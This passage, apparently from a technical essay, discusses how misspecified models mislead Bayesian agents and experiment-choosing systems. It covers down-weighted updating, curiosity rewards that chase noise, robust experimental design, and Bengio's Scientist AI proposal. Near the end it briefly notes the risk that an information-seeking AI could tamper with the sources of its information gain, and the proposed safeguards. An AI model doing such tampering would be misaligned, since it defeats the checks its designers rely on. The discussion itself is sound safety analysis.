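Grünwald and van Ommen's repair changes Bayes' rule by raising the probability of each observation to a power $\eta$, the *learning rate*:

$$p_\eta(h\mid o)\;\propto\;p(h)\,p(o\mid h)^{\eta}$$

This is the ordinary rule when $\eta=1$, and the agent never learns when $\eta=0$. Values in between give the data less weight relative to the prior. For the stone on the scale, this is the same as dividing the assumed noise variance by $\eta$. If the true variance is four times the assumed one, $\eta=1/4$ brings the realised gain back to $1/(2n)$ nats.

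In regression the right learning rate is not obvious in advance, so the *SafeBayes* algorithm tries a range of values, from 1 down to 1/256 in the main experiment. For each value it goes through the data in order, updates the beliefs and scores the prediction of the next point. The score is the average loss of a single hypothesis drawn from the current beliefs, instead of the loss of the averaged prediction. Scoring the averaged prediction rewards hypercompression and tends to select a learning rate close to 1. A single hypothesis does not benefit from averaging, so the score is good only if the beliefs concentrate on hypotheses that are good individually.

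Grünwald and van Ommen found that SafeBayes was only slightly worse than ordinary updating in the control experiment and far better with the easy points. With those points included, it needed about twice as many points to reach the same accuracy, as one would expect when half of them carry little information. In a related test with polynomial curves, SafeBayes chose a learning rate of about 0.4. Ordinary updating also worked well when they fixed the noise variance well above its best value. Familiar methods of choosing between models, including several forms of cross-validation, had severe problems on the same data.

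Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the set-up to cause trouble, and the effect is smaller when the easy points have a little noise of their own. But they report that Rianne de Heide found the same overfitting, and the same improvement with SafeBayes, in daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and in air pollution measurements from London. Later papers that use down-weighted updating in the design of experiments include *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) and *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026).

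In the supplementary material to the 2017 paper, Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that this repair cannot fix some problems of misspecification. One such problem is a false belief in drift, whose effects the repair can only reduce. For the agent that made both mistakes about the stone, a learning rate of 1/4 lowers the expected gain from 0.072 to 0.036 bits per reading and the realised gain from 0.28 to about 0.037. The two gains are now nearly equal, but neither fades, because the agent still believes that the weight changes between readings.

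## Neural world models with limited capacity

The agents so far updated their beliefs exactly and had little to learn, such as the bias of a coin or the weight of a stone. An agent that learns from images usually makes its predictions with a neural network, whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. Nobody can compute an exact posterior over that many weights, so these agents replace information gain with substitutes that are easier to calculate. These substitutes can keep rewarding noise even when the network could represent the noise correctly, because training, memory and computing time are also limited.

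### Substitutes for information gain

One substitute uses an *ensemble*, a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights. The agent treats the $M$ networks as $M$ equally probable hypotheses and puts their predictions $p_m$ into the entropy formula:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(a)\approx H\Big[\tfrac1M\sum_m p_m(o\mid a)\Big]-\tfrac1M\sum_m H\big[p_m(o\mid a)\big]$$

The result measures how much the networks disagree. With $M$ networks, it cannot exceed $\log_2 M$ bits, which is 2.3 bits for five networks. A version that takes less computation uses only the variance of the networks' predictions. Some other agents keep an approximate posterior over the weights, for example a separate normal distribution for each weight. Others measure learning progress.

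The theory applies to exact posteriors. Caron and colleagues' proof that the bonus fades assumes that the prior covers the true dynamics and that the next state is a fixed function of the present state and action, plus normally distributed noise of constant size. For one family of models they give a rate of $n^{-1/(2+d/\alpha)}$, where $n$ is the amount of data, $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $\alpha$ measures how smooth the function is. With four dimensions and $\alpha=1$ this is $n^{-1/6}$, so halving the bonus can take 64 times as much data.

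In their experiments, Caron and colleagues often used an ensemble instead of the exact posterior. One task was Mountain Car, in which a simulated car has to build up momentum to leave a valley. They made the noise larger at high speeds and near the bottom of the valley, which the theorem does not allow for. The ensemble's disagreement still fell towards zero as data accumulated, while prediction error and predictive entropy levelled off. An agent that planned its route by expected information gain reached the goal within 1,000 steps in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 8 of 20 for an agent that used predictive entropy.

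In *EUBRL*, Ma and Lee (2025) prove that a related agent explores almost optimally in worlds with finitely many states, again for "sufficiently expressive priors". They also construct a case in which a confidently wrong prior may lead the agent to choose the worse of two options an unlimited number of times, because it estimates that it has little left to learn. They leave the extension to neural networks for future work.

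### Networks that memorise different noise

Suppose each network in an ensemble predicts the next frame of the 200-pixel television from the present one. In static, one frame carries no information about the next, so the correct prediction is 50% for every pixel. But a network can pick up accidental patterns in the frames it has seen. If its predictions are weighted sums of the 200 input pixels, then after $n$ frames these patterns give each prediction an error with a variance of about $200/(n-200)$ times that of the noise. This ratio is about a quarter after 1,000 frames and 2% after 10,000. Networks trained on different frames pick up different accidental patterns, so their predictions disagree.

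The disagreement is reasonable, because a Bayesian agent with the same model would be just as unsure. The model has 200 weights for each of 200 pixels, or 40,000 in all, so after 1,000 frames the Bayesian agent expects to gain about 20 nats of information from the next one. The agent that learned a single probability per pixel expected 0.1. The Bayesian agent's expected gain still falls as $1/n$, but it takes 200 times as many frames to reach the same level.

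The networks' disagreement about static stops fading if they learn only from recent data. Many agents train on a *replay buffer*, a store of limited size that drops old observations to make room for new ones. If each network always fits its own last 1,000 frames, the accidental patterns it learns change but never weaken, and the disagreement stays at a quarter of the noise variance. Sharing one buffer helps because the networks then learn the same accidental patterns. But if a network has more weights than the buffer has data, it can fit the data perfectly in many ways, so networks that agree on every stored frame can still disagree about the next one.

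Hou and colleagues tested an ensemble of networks on another version of Mountain Car, with an extra action that freezes the car and shows the agent random numbers instead of the car's position and speed. The ensemble agent covered 91% of the possible states without this action and 61% with it. Memorised noise may not be the reason for the drop, since every use of the action also wastes a step, and the experiment did not measure what the networks disagreed about.

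### Progress on data the network has just seen

Whether learning progress protects an agent from noise depends on which observations the agent uses to measure improvement. No amount of training can improve on a 50% prediction for a fair coin, but an agent can still record progress if it measures its error on the flip it has just trained on. Suppose a network with a single weight predicts the chance of heads, and after each flip moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards the result (1 for heads, 0 for tails). If it starts at 0.5 and the coin lands heads, the prediction rises to 0.55. The squared error for that flip falls from 0.25 to 0.2025, so the agent records progress of 0.0475. But the expected error for the next flip rises from 0.25 to 0.2525, because 0.55 is a worse prediction than 0.5. In the long run the agent records an average progress of 0.05 per flip, half the training step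 of 0.1, while its real progress averages zero.

*Curiosity-Critic* tested this kind of reward in its grid, where the left half shows fixed patterns and the right half shows coin-flip pixels. All agents trained the same type of network, with 1,024 hidden units, for 35,000 steps in each of five runs. The table shows the network's final error on the fixed patterns and the share of the last 5,000 steps that the agent spent among them. Random network distillation (RND) is a bonus for unfamiliar inputs.

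| Reward | Late steps in the learnable half | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | about 0% | 7.11 |
| RND on the pixels | 1.3% | 6.84 |
| Bonus for rarely visited cells | 58.7% | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 32.2% | 2.94 |
| None (random walk) | 42.6% | 2.35 |
| RND on the agent's position | 52.8% | 2.22 |
| Learned critic, lookup table | 32.0% | 1.91 |
| Learned critic, neural network | 70.9% | 1.86 |
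| Critic with the true noise level | 95.3% | 1.74 |

When rewarded for prediction error or RND on the pixels, the agent stayed with the noise. One-step progress did much better, but still worse than a random walk. *Curiosity-Critic* attributes this to the high variability of a measurement based on one observation. The coin example suggests a further cause, that the measured progress is also too high on average.

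The paper's own method replaces the one-step comparison with a learned baseline. A second network, the critic, predicts what the error in each cell will be just after a training step, and the reward is the current error minus this prediction. Averaging over many visits makes the reward steadier. But the critic also learns from observations the world model has just trained on, so the reward for noise should remain slightly too high on average.

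Time spent with the noise does not fully explain the final errors. The bonus for rarely visited cells kept the agent in the learnable half more often than a random walk did, but its final error was more than twice the random walk's. With the lookup-table critic, the agent spent as little time in the learnable half as it did with one-step progress, yet its final error was close to the lowest. The order of a network's training data may also matter. The experiment did not vary the size of the world model, so it cannot show how capacity affects any of these rewards.

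### Progress on new data

Hou and colleagues avoid counting memorisation as progress by scoring each observation before the world model trains on it. Their method, *learning progress monitoring* (LPM), uses a second network to predict the error that the previous version of the world model would have made. The reward is this prediction minus the current version's error, with both errors on a logarithmic scale. Once the world model has learned that a coin is fair, neither version does better on a new flip, so the reward averages zero.

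They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the reward is at least a constant multiple of the information gain and is zero only when the gain is zero. The reward for noise could still be too high, because the proof gives only a lower bound. The proof also measures the improvement on the data used to fit the network, which the algorithm does not do.

The first experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each image of a 0 was followed by the same image, and each image of a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's rewards for both kinds of transition reached zero after about 150 training steps. The *aleatoric mapping agent* (AMA), an older method that subtracts an estimate of the noise, took about 400 steps and rewarded the two kinds differently until then. EDT, which rewards observations unlike earlier ones, kept giving higher rewards for the random digits.

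In a 3D maze with 2,176 positions, Hou and colleagues compared three conditions: no noise, a wall of static, and an action that showed the agent a random photograph. LPM visited 1,348 positions on average, 95 more than the next best method. But it visited 1,434 positions with the wall of static and about 1,269 without noise, so differences of this size may partly be chance. In Mountain Car, the noisy action reduced LPM's coverage from 77% to 67%, the smallest drop of any method. LPM's lead over the ensemble, which covered 61%, was smaller than the standard deviation across LPM's five runs.

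The researchers also added idle actions to six Atari games, and in the noisy version these actions replaced the screen with a random photograph. LPM performed best in four of the games. In Space Invaders, its score was 3.9% lower with the photographs than without them, while the score of EME, the best method without noise, fell to zero. These experiments also did not vary the world model's capacity.

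### Forgetting and relearning

Measuring progress on new data does not help if the network forgets. Suppose the network with one weight has to predict both a white wall, which is always 1, and a pixel of static, which is 0 or 1 at random. Its input doesn't indicate which one the agent is looking at. The agent observes the wall 20 times, then the static 20 times, and keeps alternating.

At the wall, the prediction climbs towards 1, so it is much too high when the agent returns to the static. The expected squared error for a new static pixel is then 0.45, and 20 observations bring it down to 0.27. The prediction does improve, but only because the network relearns that static averages one half. Each visit to the wall also lowers the error there, from 0.21 to 0.003. An agent with this reward can go back and forth between the wall and the static forever, like the agent that kept weighing a stone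 because it wrongly thought the weight was drifting.

A larger network could learn separate predictions for the wall and the static. But large networks also tend to overwrite what they have learned when they train on something else for a long time.

*Curiosity-Critic* starts from a reward that would prevent this cycle. The reward adds up the change in error across everything the agent has ever seen, so whatever the network forgets about the static while the agent is at the wall is subtracted from what it learns there. Recomputing all those errors at every step would take too much computation. The paper shows that, without discounting, the total over a run equals the sum of each observation's error at the time of the visit minus its error at the end of training. The method then uses the critic's prediction in place of the error at the end of training.

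This last step brings the problem back because the critic learns about a place only from errors recorded during visits, just after a training step. Those errors don't reflect the forgetting that happens while the agent is elsewhere. In the wall example, the practical version of the reward would reinforce relearning on every visit.

### A network that is too small

Some errors remain because no setting of a network's weights would remove them. For example, a lamp might light up when exactly one of two randomly set switches is on. A network that can only add up the contributions of its inputs cannot represent this rule. Its best prediction is always one half, with a squared error of 0.25, even though the switches completely determine whether the lamp is on.

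With enough data, all networks of this kind predict one half. The members of an ensemble then no longer disagree and the learning progress is zero, so the agent stops seeking out the lamp without having learned to predict it. Lahlou and colleagues (2021) argue in *DEUP* that posterior variance misses ignorance that comes from misspecification. They propose to measure epistemic uncertainty as the network's error minus the error of the best possible predictor. For the lamp, this difference is 0.25.

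That describes what the agent does not know well, since a better network would remove the error. But it is a bad reward for an agent that cannot get a better network, because the agent would receive 0.25 at every visit to the lamp forever, just as an agent that follows prediction error keeps being rewarded for watching static.

In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) introduced AMA, an early attempt to separate the parts of the error. They divide the expected squared error into noise, *bias* (the average prediction is wrong) and *variance* (the prediction depends on which data the network happened to see). They want to reward only the variance, but the agent observes only the total error. AMA's network therefore predicts both the next observation and the noise around it, and the reward is the actual squared error minus the predicted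 noise.

For the lamp, though, the best-fitting noise estimate is 0.25. This estimate counts the bias as noise, so the reward goes to zero even though the lamp involves no noise. In small simulated mazes with a television, AMA kept exploring where agents that followed prediction error got stuck. AMA did less well in the later Mountain Car test by Hou and colleagues, where its coverage fell from 33% to 13% when they added the noisy action.

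*Curiosity-Critic* deliberately treats errors that the network cannot reduce as noise. It includes them in its baseline, which the paper describes as an efficient use of finite capacity. The critic that knew the true noise level did best in the grid, where the network could learn the fixed patterns. If the network had been too small to learn those patterns, that critic would have kept rewarding the agent for visiting them, while a learned critic could have directed the agent elsewhere. But with a learned baseline, the agent cannot tell a difficult pattern from a random one, so it may abandon a pattern that a larger network could learn.

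### A television with a hidden program

Computers usually produce static with a *pseudorandom generator*, a program that turns a starting number, called the *seed*, into a long sequence that looks random. If the seed has 32 bits and the agent knows the program, the agent has about 4.3 billion hypotheses, one for each seed. One frame of 200 pixels rules out practically all the wrong ones, so an agent fast enough to test every seed gains 32 bits from the first frame and predicts all later frames perfectly.

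The pixels may look like coin flips to an agent that cannot test them all. If the agent models them as fair coins, its model is wrong but makes the best predictions the agent can manage, so the agent gets bored as it would with real static.

An agent that considers the right hypotheses but cannot compute the exact posterior is worse off. Each seed determines the next frame, but the agent doesn't know which seed is right, so the entropy formula gives an expected gain of 32 bits. If the agent's approximate posterior doesn't change when the frame arrives, the expected gain from the following frame is 32 bits again. The agent can then stay at the television forever, even though its hypothesis class is well specified and exact updating would end its interest after one frame.

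Some random number generators are partly predictable. A classic design multiplies the last number by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the last 32 binary digits. With suitable constants, the final digit alternates between 0 and 1. The fifth digit from the end repeats every 32 numbers, and the twentieth repeats only after about a million. A network that stores one number can predict the final digit, and one that stores 32 can predict the fifth from the end. The twentieth will look random to most networks.

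In *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, Crutchfield and Feldman (2001) describe the general effect that a regularity an observer misses appears as randomness. Someone who looks at the alternating digits one at a time measures 1 bit of entropy per digit, while someone who looks at them in sequence finds no uncertainty after the first digit. For a good cryptographic generator with a 256-bit seed, nobody knows a feasible way to tell the output from true randomness, but the best possible predictor would still make no errors. A reward based on how much an agent's error exceeds that predictor's would therefore treat all of the agent's error as reducible, although no real agent could reduce it.

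### A target the network can learn

Burda and colleagues designed RND to avoid both randomness and misspecification. It uses two networks. One has fixed random weights and turns each observation into a list of numbers, and the other, the predictor, learns to reproduce those numbers. The fixed network always gives the same output for the same observation, so the prediction task involves no chance. If both networks have the same design, the target is inside the model class, because some setting of the predictor's weights copies the fixed network perfectly.

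The predictor's error tends to be high for observations unlike those it has trained on, so the error works as a novelty bonus. RND agents given only this bonus consistently found more than half of the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards.

The method works only because the predictor learns imperfectly. If it matched the fixed network on every input after a few examples, new observations would produce no reward. Burda and colleagues tested this objection on MNIST digits and found that the error on a rarely seen digit fell only as the predictor trained on more examples of it.

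The same imperfection can make static attractive. A television that shows one of six pictures at random soon becomes familiar, although nobody can predict which picture comes next. But 200 black-and-white pixels have about $10^{60}$ possible patterns, so almost every frame of static is new. In the *Curiosity-Critic* grid, the agent therefore stayed with the noise when RND received the pixels, but not when RND received the agent's position. The fixed network for the pixels had about 42,000 weights and gave 128 numbers per frame, so by a simple count a few hundred frames should be enough to determine the weights. The predictor took one small training step per frame, and the agent was still staying with the noise after 35,000 steps.

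Even when a bonus fades, the agent may not become less curious. Burda and colleagues divide the bonus by a running estimate of its typical variation to keep it at a consistent scale, and *Curiosity-Critic* does something similar. If the bonuses from all sources shrink tenfold, this division eventually scales them back up, so they keep their influence relative to the task reward. Dividing an information-gain bonus in this way would also remove the benefit of its fading.

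## Choosing experiments with an imperfect set of hypotheses

Scientists who cannot make every measurement face the same choice as an agent with several coins to flip. In *Bayesian experimental design*, which goes back to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley, they choose by expected information gain. The scientist writes down a statistical model, which gives the probability of each result of each possible experiment for every value of the unknown quantities. A computer calculates each experiment's expected gain. The scientist runs the experiment with the highest expected gain, updates the probabilities and starts again.

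An exact formula is rarely available, so the computer uses simulation. It repeatedly draws values of the unknown quantities from the current beliefs, simulates a result from those values, and calculates how much more probable the result is under them than under the beliefs as a whole. Barlas and colleagues used 10,000 simulated results for each candidate experiment. They point out that the scientist relies on the model twice, first to simulate these results and then to interpret the real one.

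### A detector that drifts

Suppose a laboratory can divide 1,000 readings among 21 coatings, all of which are stable. Coating 1 sits under a bright lamp, and the detector above it drifts. The other twenty coatings have their own detector, and the scientists' model is right about them. No hypothesis in the model includes a drifting detector. Instead, the model lets the reflectance of coating 1 change between readings, with a variance equal to 1% of the variance of the random error in a reading. The detector drifts by exactly the amount that the model attributes to the coating.

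The numbers are the same as for the stone that the agent wrongly believed to be changing. The expected gain from another reading of coating 1 is always at least 0.072 bits. For a stable coating, it falls below that after ten readings, so the twenty stable coatings get at most 200 readings in total and coating 1 gets at least 800. Those 800 readings yield more than 57 bits of apparent information, all of it about the detector. By the end, the detector is typically off by about three times the random error of a reading. The scientists conclude that the coating has changed by that much, and they calculate an uncertainty only a tenth the size of the supposed change.

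The later readings contain almost no information about the coating. If the detector was correct at the start, an analysis that allowed for its drift would give all the readings after the fiftieth a combined weight of less than 1%. Even an endless series would determine the coating's reflectance only as well as ten or eleven readings from a stable detector.

The agent with the stone could have noticed that its squared prediction errors were 5% too small. The coating scientists have no such clue, because any given series of readings is equally probable under a changing coating with a stable detector and a stable coating with a changing detector. The model's predictions are perfectly calibrated and the realised gain matches the forecast.

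Measuring a reference tile of known reflectance would distinguish between the two explanations. But the scientists' model assumes the detector is stable, so every hypothesis in it predicts the same reading and the expected gain is zero. The missing hypothesis therefore leads the scientists to overestimate the value of a useless measurement and to see no value in the one that would expose their mistake.

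A batch effect causes a milder version of this problem. Suppose a test kit measures a concentration with a random error of 0.1, but all the tests in one box share an unknown offset, typically about 1, which the model omits. A slower method has a random error of 0.5 and no offset. The model always predicts more information from the kit, so the scientist keeps choosing it. After 20 tests from the same box, the scientist calculates an uncertainty of 0.02, but the real error is about 1. With 20 measurements from the slower method, the real error would have been about 0.11. The expected gain from the kit fades as usual, but the budget may run out first.

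### Objectives that trust the model less

Decades ago, statisticians studied how wrong inputs affect Bayesian conclusions, but the review *Optimal experimental design* (2024) notes that much less work exists on how wrong inputs affect the choice of experiments. *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (2022) ranks experiments by the expected information gain that would remain after the least favourable small change to the prior. This reweighting of the hypotheses guards against a badly chosen prior, but it does not add the possibility of a drifting detector, which the coating model lacks.

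Catanach and Das (2023), in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, propose one criterion for how well an experiment withstands errors in the model and another for how well it can detect them. The second criterion could give the reference tile a value. But Abdulsamad and colleagues point out that the approach requires the scientist to specify a wider class of models that contains the true process.

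Barlas and colleagues change both the updating rule and the objective. Their rule replaces the probability of a result with a loss $\ell_h(o)$, which measures how badly hypothesis $h$ fits result $o$:

$$p_\eta(h\mid o)\;\propto\;p(h)\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_h(o)}$$

If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, this is the down-weighted updating that Grünwald and van Ommen used. Another version gives little weight to results far from the prediction. It allows larger deviations early in a campaign, when the predictions are still poor, than it does later.

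The new objective, the *Gibbs expected information gain*, is still an average of the KL divergence from prior to posterior. But it weights each possible result $o$ in proportion to $\sum_h p(h)\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_h(o)}$ instead of by its predicted probability, so a result that looks contaminated counts for less when choosing an experiment as well as when updating.

They tested the method on four simulated problems:

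- fitting a straight line
- choosing when to take blood samples to learn how a body absorbs a drug
- learning a consumer's preferences from choices between baskets of goods
- finding two hidden signal sources on a plane

Each problem had one version with the correct noise model, one in which 30% to 50% of the results could be outliers, and one with the wrong noise distribution. The table gives the error of the final predictions, first for standard design and then for the new method. For the consumer problem this is the root mean squared error, and for the others it is a distance between the predicted and true distributions of results.

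| Problem (experiments) | Correct noise model | Outliers | Wrong noise distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (10) | 0.134 → 0.077 | 0.548 → 0.480 | 0.162 → 0.113 |
| Blood samples (5) | 0.111 → 0.348 | 0.516 → 0.367 | 0.237 → 0.204 |
| Consumer (10) | 0.144 → 0.139 | 0.205 → 0.150 | 0.346 → 0.322 |
| Signal sources (30) | 0.0001 → 0.0011 | 0.124 → 0.039 | 0.046 → 0.049 |

The new method did better with outliers in all four problems. The drawback of its caution is clearest for the blood samples, where the error tripled when the model was right. The learning rate $\eta$ was only 0.2 there, because Barlas and colleagues expected half of the results to be outliers. A rate of 0.8 reduced the extra error but also removed much of the protection against outliers. Scientists have to choose the rate before they have any data, and few methods exist for doing so. The improvement for the straight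 line with the correct noise model is a special case, because the prior was deliberately poor. One true coefficient was 10, ten standard deviations from the prior's centre.

Most of the benefit came from the new updating rule, and the rest came from the new objective for choosing experiments. Barlas and colleagues also ran a hybrid that used the new rule but chose experiments by the standard formula. With outliers, the hybrid achieved 72% of the full improvement for the straight line, 79% for the blood samples and 86% for the signal sources.

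These experiments show poor inference and badly placed measurements, but not attraction to noise. In the search for signal sources, when there were no outliers, standard design concentrated its measurements around the two sources. With outliers, it didn't, and it failed to find the sources. But a measurement was equally likely to be an outlier anywhere on the plane, so there was no noisier location to attract the measurements.

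One of the blood-sample tests came closer. In half of the runs with wrong noise, the part of the noise that grows with the drug's concentration had ten times the assumed variance. The total noise variance was almost ten times what the model assumed near the peak concentration, less than two hours after the dose, but only about one and a half times after 24 hours. Early samples should therefore have looked more informative than they were. But the scores for this test measure final predictions, not how many samples the method took near the peak.

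### Planning for the worst case

Abdulsamad and colleagues treat design as a game. The scientist chooses an experiment, then an imaginary opponent chooses the process that generates the results to minimise the information gain. The opponent's process must stay within a fixed KL divergence of the scientist's model. The scientist's best strategy is to maximise Sibson's α-mutual information, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and is lower when the scientist trusts the model less. The matching update raises each probability to the power $\alpha$, so down-weighting follows from the game instead of being an extra assumption.

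When $\alpha$ is close to 1, the objective is approximately

$$\mathrm{EIG}-\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}\!\left[\ln\frac{p(h\mid o)}{p(h)}\right]$$

It therefore penalises experiments whose information gain varies a lot between outcomes. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the opponent becomes so powerful that no experiment has any value.

They tested this on two problems with wrong noise models. The first was a straight line whose errors had heavier tails than the scientist assumed. Standard design and updating gave an error of 0.257, and the robust version reduced it only to 0.247. The second was an A/B test, which divides participants between two variants to compare their success rates. The scientist assumed that participants responded independently, but each group as a whole also deviated at random from its variant's true success rate. The scientist's model omitted this batch effect, which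 adding participants to a group does not average away. The robust version reduced the error from 0.106 to 0.071.

With 100 participants, standard design assigned 41 to one variant and 59 to the other, so the missing batch effect did not concentrate participants on either variant. With $\alpha$ below about 0.15, the robust objective assigned all 100 to one variant and relied on the prior for the other. That lowered the average error in these simulations, but a company that wanted to compare its two variants might not be satisfied with that allocation. Abdulsamad and colleagues acknowledge that planning for the worst case can make designs too conservative. Both problems used a wrong noise model, so the results do not show how much worse the method performs than standard design when the model is right.

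They also compared the realised gain that each approach calculated over 10,000 simulated experiments. The standard approach appeared to gain more, but its credible intervals contained the true values much less often than they should have. Part of its larger gain came from overconfidence, as with the agent that underestimated the noise of its scale. This comparison used randomly drawn experiments, so the inflated gain did not affect what the scientist measured.

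Noise in the calculation itself can also lead a scientist to choose a poor experiment. In a version of the straight-line problem with ten unknown coefficients, a search that relied on simulated estimates of the gain without allowing for their errors ended up about 10% below the best achievable value. A randomised policy that allowed for those errors by staying closer to its starting point ended up about 2% below.

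How would these objectives treat the coatings? For one reading with normally distributed error, a prior variance $P$ and an assumed noise variance $R$, the worst-case objective comes to

$$\tfrac12\ln\!\left(1+\alpha\,\frac PR\right)$$

The Gibbs expected information gain has the same formula, with $\eta$ in place of $\alpha$, if its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability. As with the stone, a value of 1/4 halves the permanent gain from coating 1, but it also shrinks the gains from the other coatings. The stable coatings now get at most 20 readings each instead of 10, and at least 600 of the 1,000 readings still go to coating 1. Under both objectives, the reference tile still has no value at any level of trust, because every hypothesis predicts its results equally well.

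### Noise models in autonomous laboratories

In an autonomous laboratory, software chooses the next measurement and instruments carry it out without waiting for a person. The software often uses a *Gaussian process*, a model that assumes similar settings give similar results. The model uses the measurements so far to calculate a prediction and a variance for every possible setting. A common rule is to measure next at the setting with the highest variance.

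*Autonomous Materials Discovery Driven by Gaussian Process Regression with Inhomogeneous Measurement Noise* (Noack, Doerk and colleagues, 2020) compares three versions of this model. One assumes no measurement noise, another assumes the same noise everywhere, and the third lets the noise vary. In a simulation, each version was used to model how the speed at which nanoparticles diffuse in a mixture of water and glycerol depends on their size, the temperature and the amount of glycerol. The random measurement error was 2% of the true value, so it was larger where diffusion was faster. After 500 measurements, the first two versions had produced local features that did not exist. The third had produced a smoother map, and the map's error had fallen much faster.

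The same group ran a real experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory, where software steered an X-ray beam over a film of gold nanorods for 15 hours and 1,520 measurements. Afterwards they calculated where the software would have measured next based on one measured quantity that had not influenced the steering. When the model included varying noise, the variance was highest where the data were noisiest. Without noise in the model, the software would not have favored those regions.

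In this case, the better model, which includes noise, directs more measurements to noisy regions. Noack and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a noisy region needs more measurements to reach the same accuracy. Under the model without noise, each measured value is exact and repeating a measurement adds no information, so noisy regions get too few measurements.

An agent's preference for noisy settings also depends on the rule it uses to choose experiments. Expected information gain depends on the ratio of the variance of the agent's estimate to the noise variance, as it did for the stone. If the noise variance is the same everywhere, choosing by this gain selects the same setting as the highest-variance rule. If one of two unrelated settings has four times the noise variance of the other, the highest-variance rule equalises the uncertainty at both, which takes four fifths of the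 measurements at the noisier setting. Expected information gain divides the measurements equally. Under both rules, the value of another measurement still shrinks as measurements accumulate.

This works only if the software has the noise variances. In the X-ray experiment, the program that analysed each image supplied them. Any error that this program did not account for, such as a slow drift, would also have been missing from the Gaussian process.

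Some laboratories deal with drift outside the model. In *A substitutional quantum defect in WS2 discovered by high-throughput computational screening* (2023), a Gaussian process chose where a scanning tunnelling microscope should measure next. Samples in such microscopes slowly drift sideways, so after each round the software calculated the shift and corrected the positions in the data. The physicists built in this correction because they already knew about the drift, so the Gaussian process did not have to learn it.

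### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a much more general system in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their *Scientist AI* is meant to help with research without pursuing goals of its own. Its world model generates theories and assigns each a probability based on the data, and its inference machine answers questions by averaging over the theories.

The designers would train a separate generator to propose experiments more often when they are expected to provide more information about the theories. Estimating this information gain directly would take too much computation, so another network would learn to predict it from simulated examples. For each example, the system would pick a candidate experiment, draw a theory from its current beliefs and simulate the result that theory predicts. People would then carry out or simulate the proposed experiments,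 and the results would go into the data for the next round.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the predictor further at the nonprofit LawZero. They train it on a fixed dataset to match the Bayesian posterior, without rewarding it for what happens after it answers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the aim as honest prediction by a system with no goals of its own. Because the training doesn't reward changes in the predictor's beliefs, it gives the predictor no incentive to favor static over anything else.

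But its advice about experiments can still be wrong in the same way as the coating model. The gain estimator learns only from results that the system's own theories generate. If none of those theories includes a drifting detector, no simulated example will either, and the estimator will learn to rate coating 1 as informative and the reference tile as uninformative. The predictor would be honest by Bengio and colleagues' definition, but they say that the posterior it approximates can be mistaken when the model class is wrong.

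Their main answer is to use a very large class. The 2026 paper requires the class to contain a correct model of the world, and argues that this is reasonable because theories can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length. An earlier paper from the same line of research, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), uses results about when a posterior converges on the truth to derive bounds on the probability of harm. The argument for a large class is strong within limits, since a few lines of code can describe a drifting detector.

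The prior makes this less reassuring. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior probability. Suppose the theory with the drifting detector needs 20 more bits than the one with the changing coating, so it starts at about one in a million. Readings of coating 1 can never change these odds, because both theories predict them equally well. Suppose also that, under the drifting-detector theory, the detector is now off by three times the random error of a reading. The expected gain from reading the reference tile then rises from zero to only about 0.000006 bits, compared with 0.072 for another reading of coating 1. A scientist who always chose the highest gain would never read the tile, even though the class contains the truth. The limits on total gain do not help either, for the same reason as with the stone.

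The proposed generator would do a little better because it samples experiments instead of always taking the best one. If it chose between the two readings in proportion to their expected gain, it would pick the tile about once in 12,000 choices. But if the detector were off by three times its random error, about four readings of the tile would usually outweigh the 20 bits.

Bengio describes the general form of this ambiguity in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. If observations do not cover all possible interventions, even an unlimited number of them can be consistent with several causal explanations, and the system should then keep every explanation that the data do not contradict. Keeping the drifting detector as a possibility would make the system's conclusions about the coating more cautious, but the system would check the detector only if that possibility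 had enough weight to affect the choice of experiment.

Approximate inference can shrink the class further. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares the search for theories to mapping mountains with only an altimeter, where nobody can be sure of having found every peak without visiting every spot. The paper also explains that limited computing power favours theories that need little computation, because the system tends to underestimate how well more complex ones fit the data. It presents this bias as partly useful, since it is why a chemist works with chemistry instead of quantum physics. But a theory in which every detector has its own hidden drift takes more computation than one in which detectors are reliable, so the same bias could remove a correct description of the noise.

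The paper proposes giving the system all existing human theories as candidates, so that it at least does not overlook what people already know. This should help with familiar problems like detector drift and batch effects, which laboratories have long documented, and the system could give them much more weight than one in a million. It cannot help with a source of noise that nobody has described. The designers also want to estimate the errors that come from limited computation and have the system act more cautiously when those errors may be large. This helps with theories the system has but cannot evaluate well, not with theories it never considered.

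They do discuss the danger that a system choosing experiments by information gain might tamper with the sources of that gain. They propose excluding such tampering from the permitted experiments and having the system treat its own computations as outside the world it reasons about. These rules would still permit the coating campaign, because it involves no tampering and every reading is real.

The way the data are recorded also matters. The 2026 paper separates claims that people make from facts, and it counts directly measured values as facts. If the laboratory records "the detector showed 0.62", the system can still allow for the possibility that the detector was wrong. If it records "the reflectance was 0.62", the drift becomes part of a supposed fact about the coating, and the system must reject any theory that contradicts it. Bengio and colleagues expect occasional errors of this kind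 and recommend checking the quality of the data and making the answers more uncertain. They also ask that the data reveal more about the true causes as the dataset grows, which 800 readings of coating 1 would not do.

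## Discovery systems that reward a language model's change of belief

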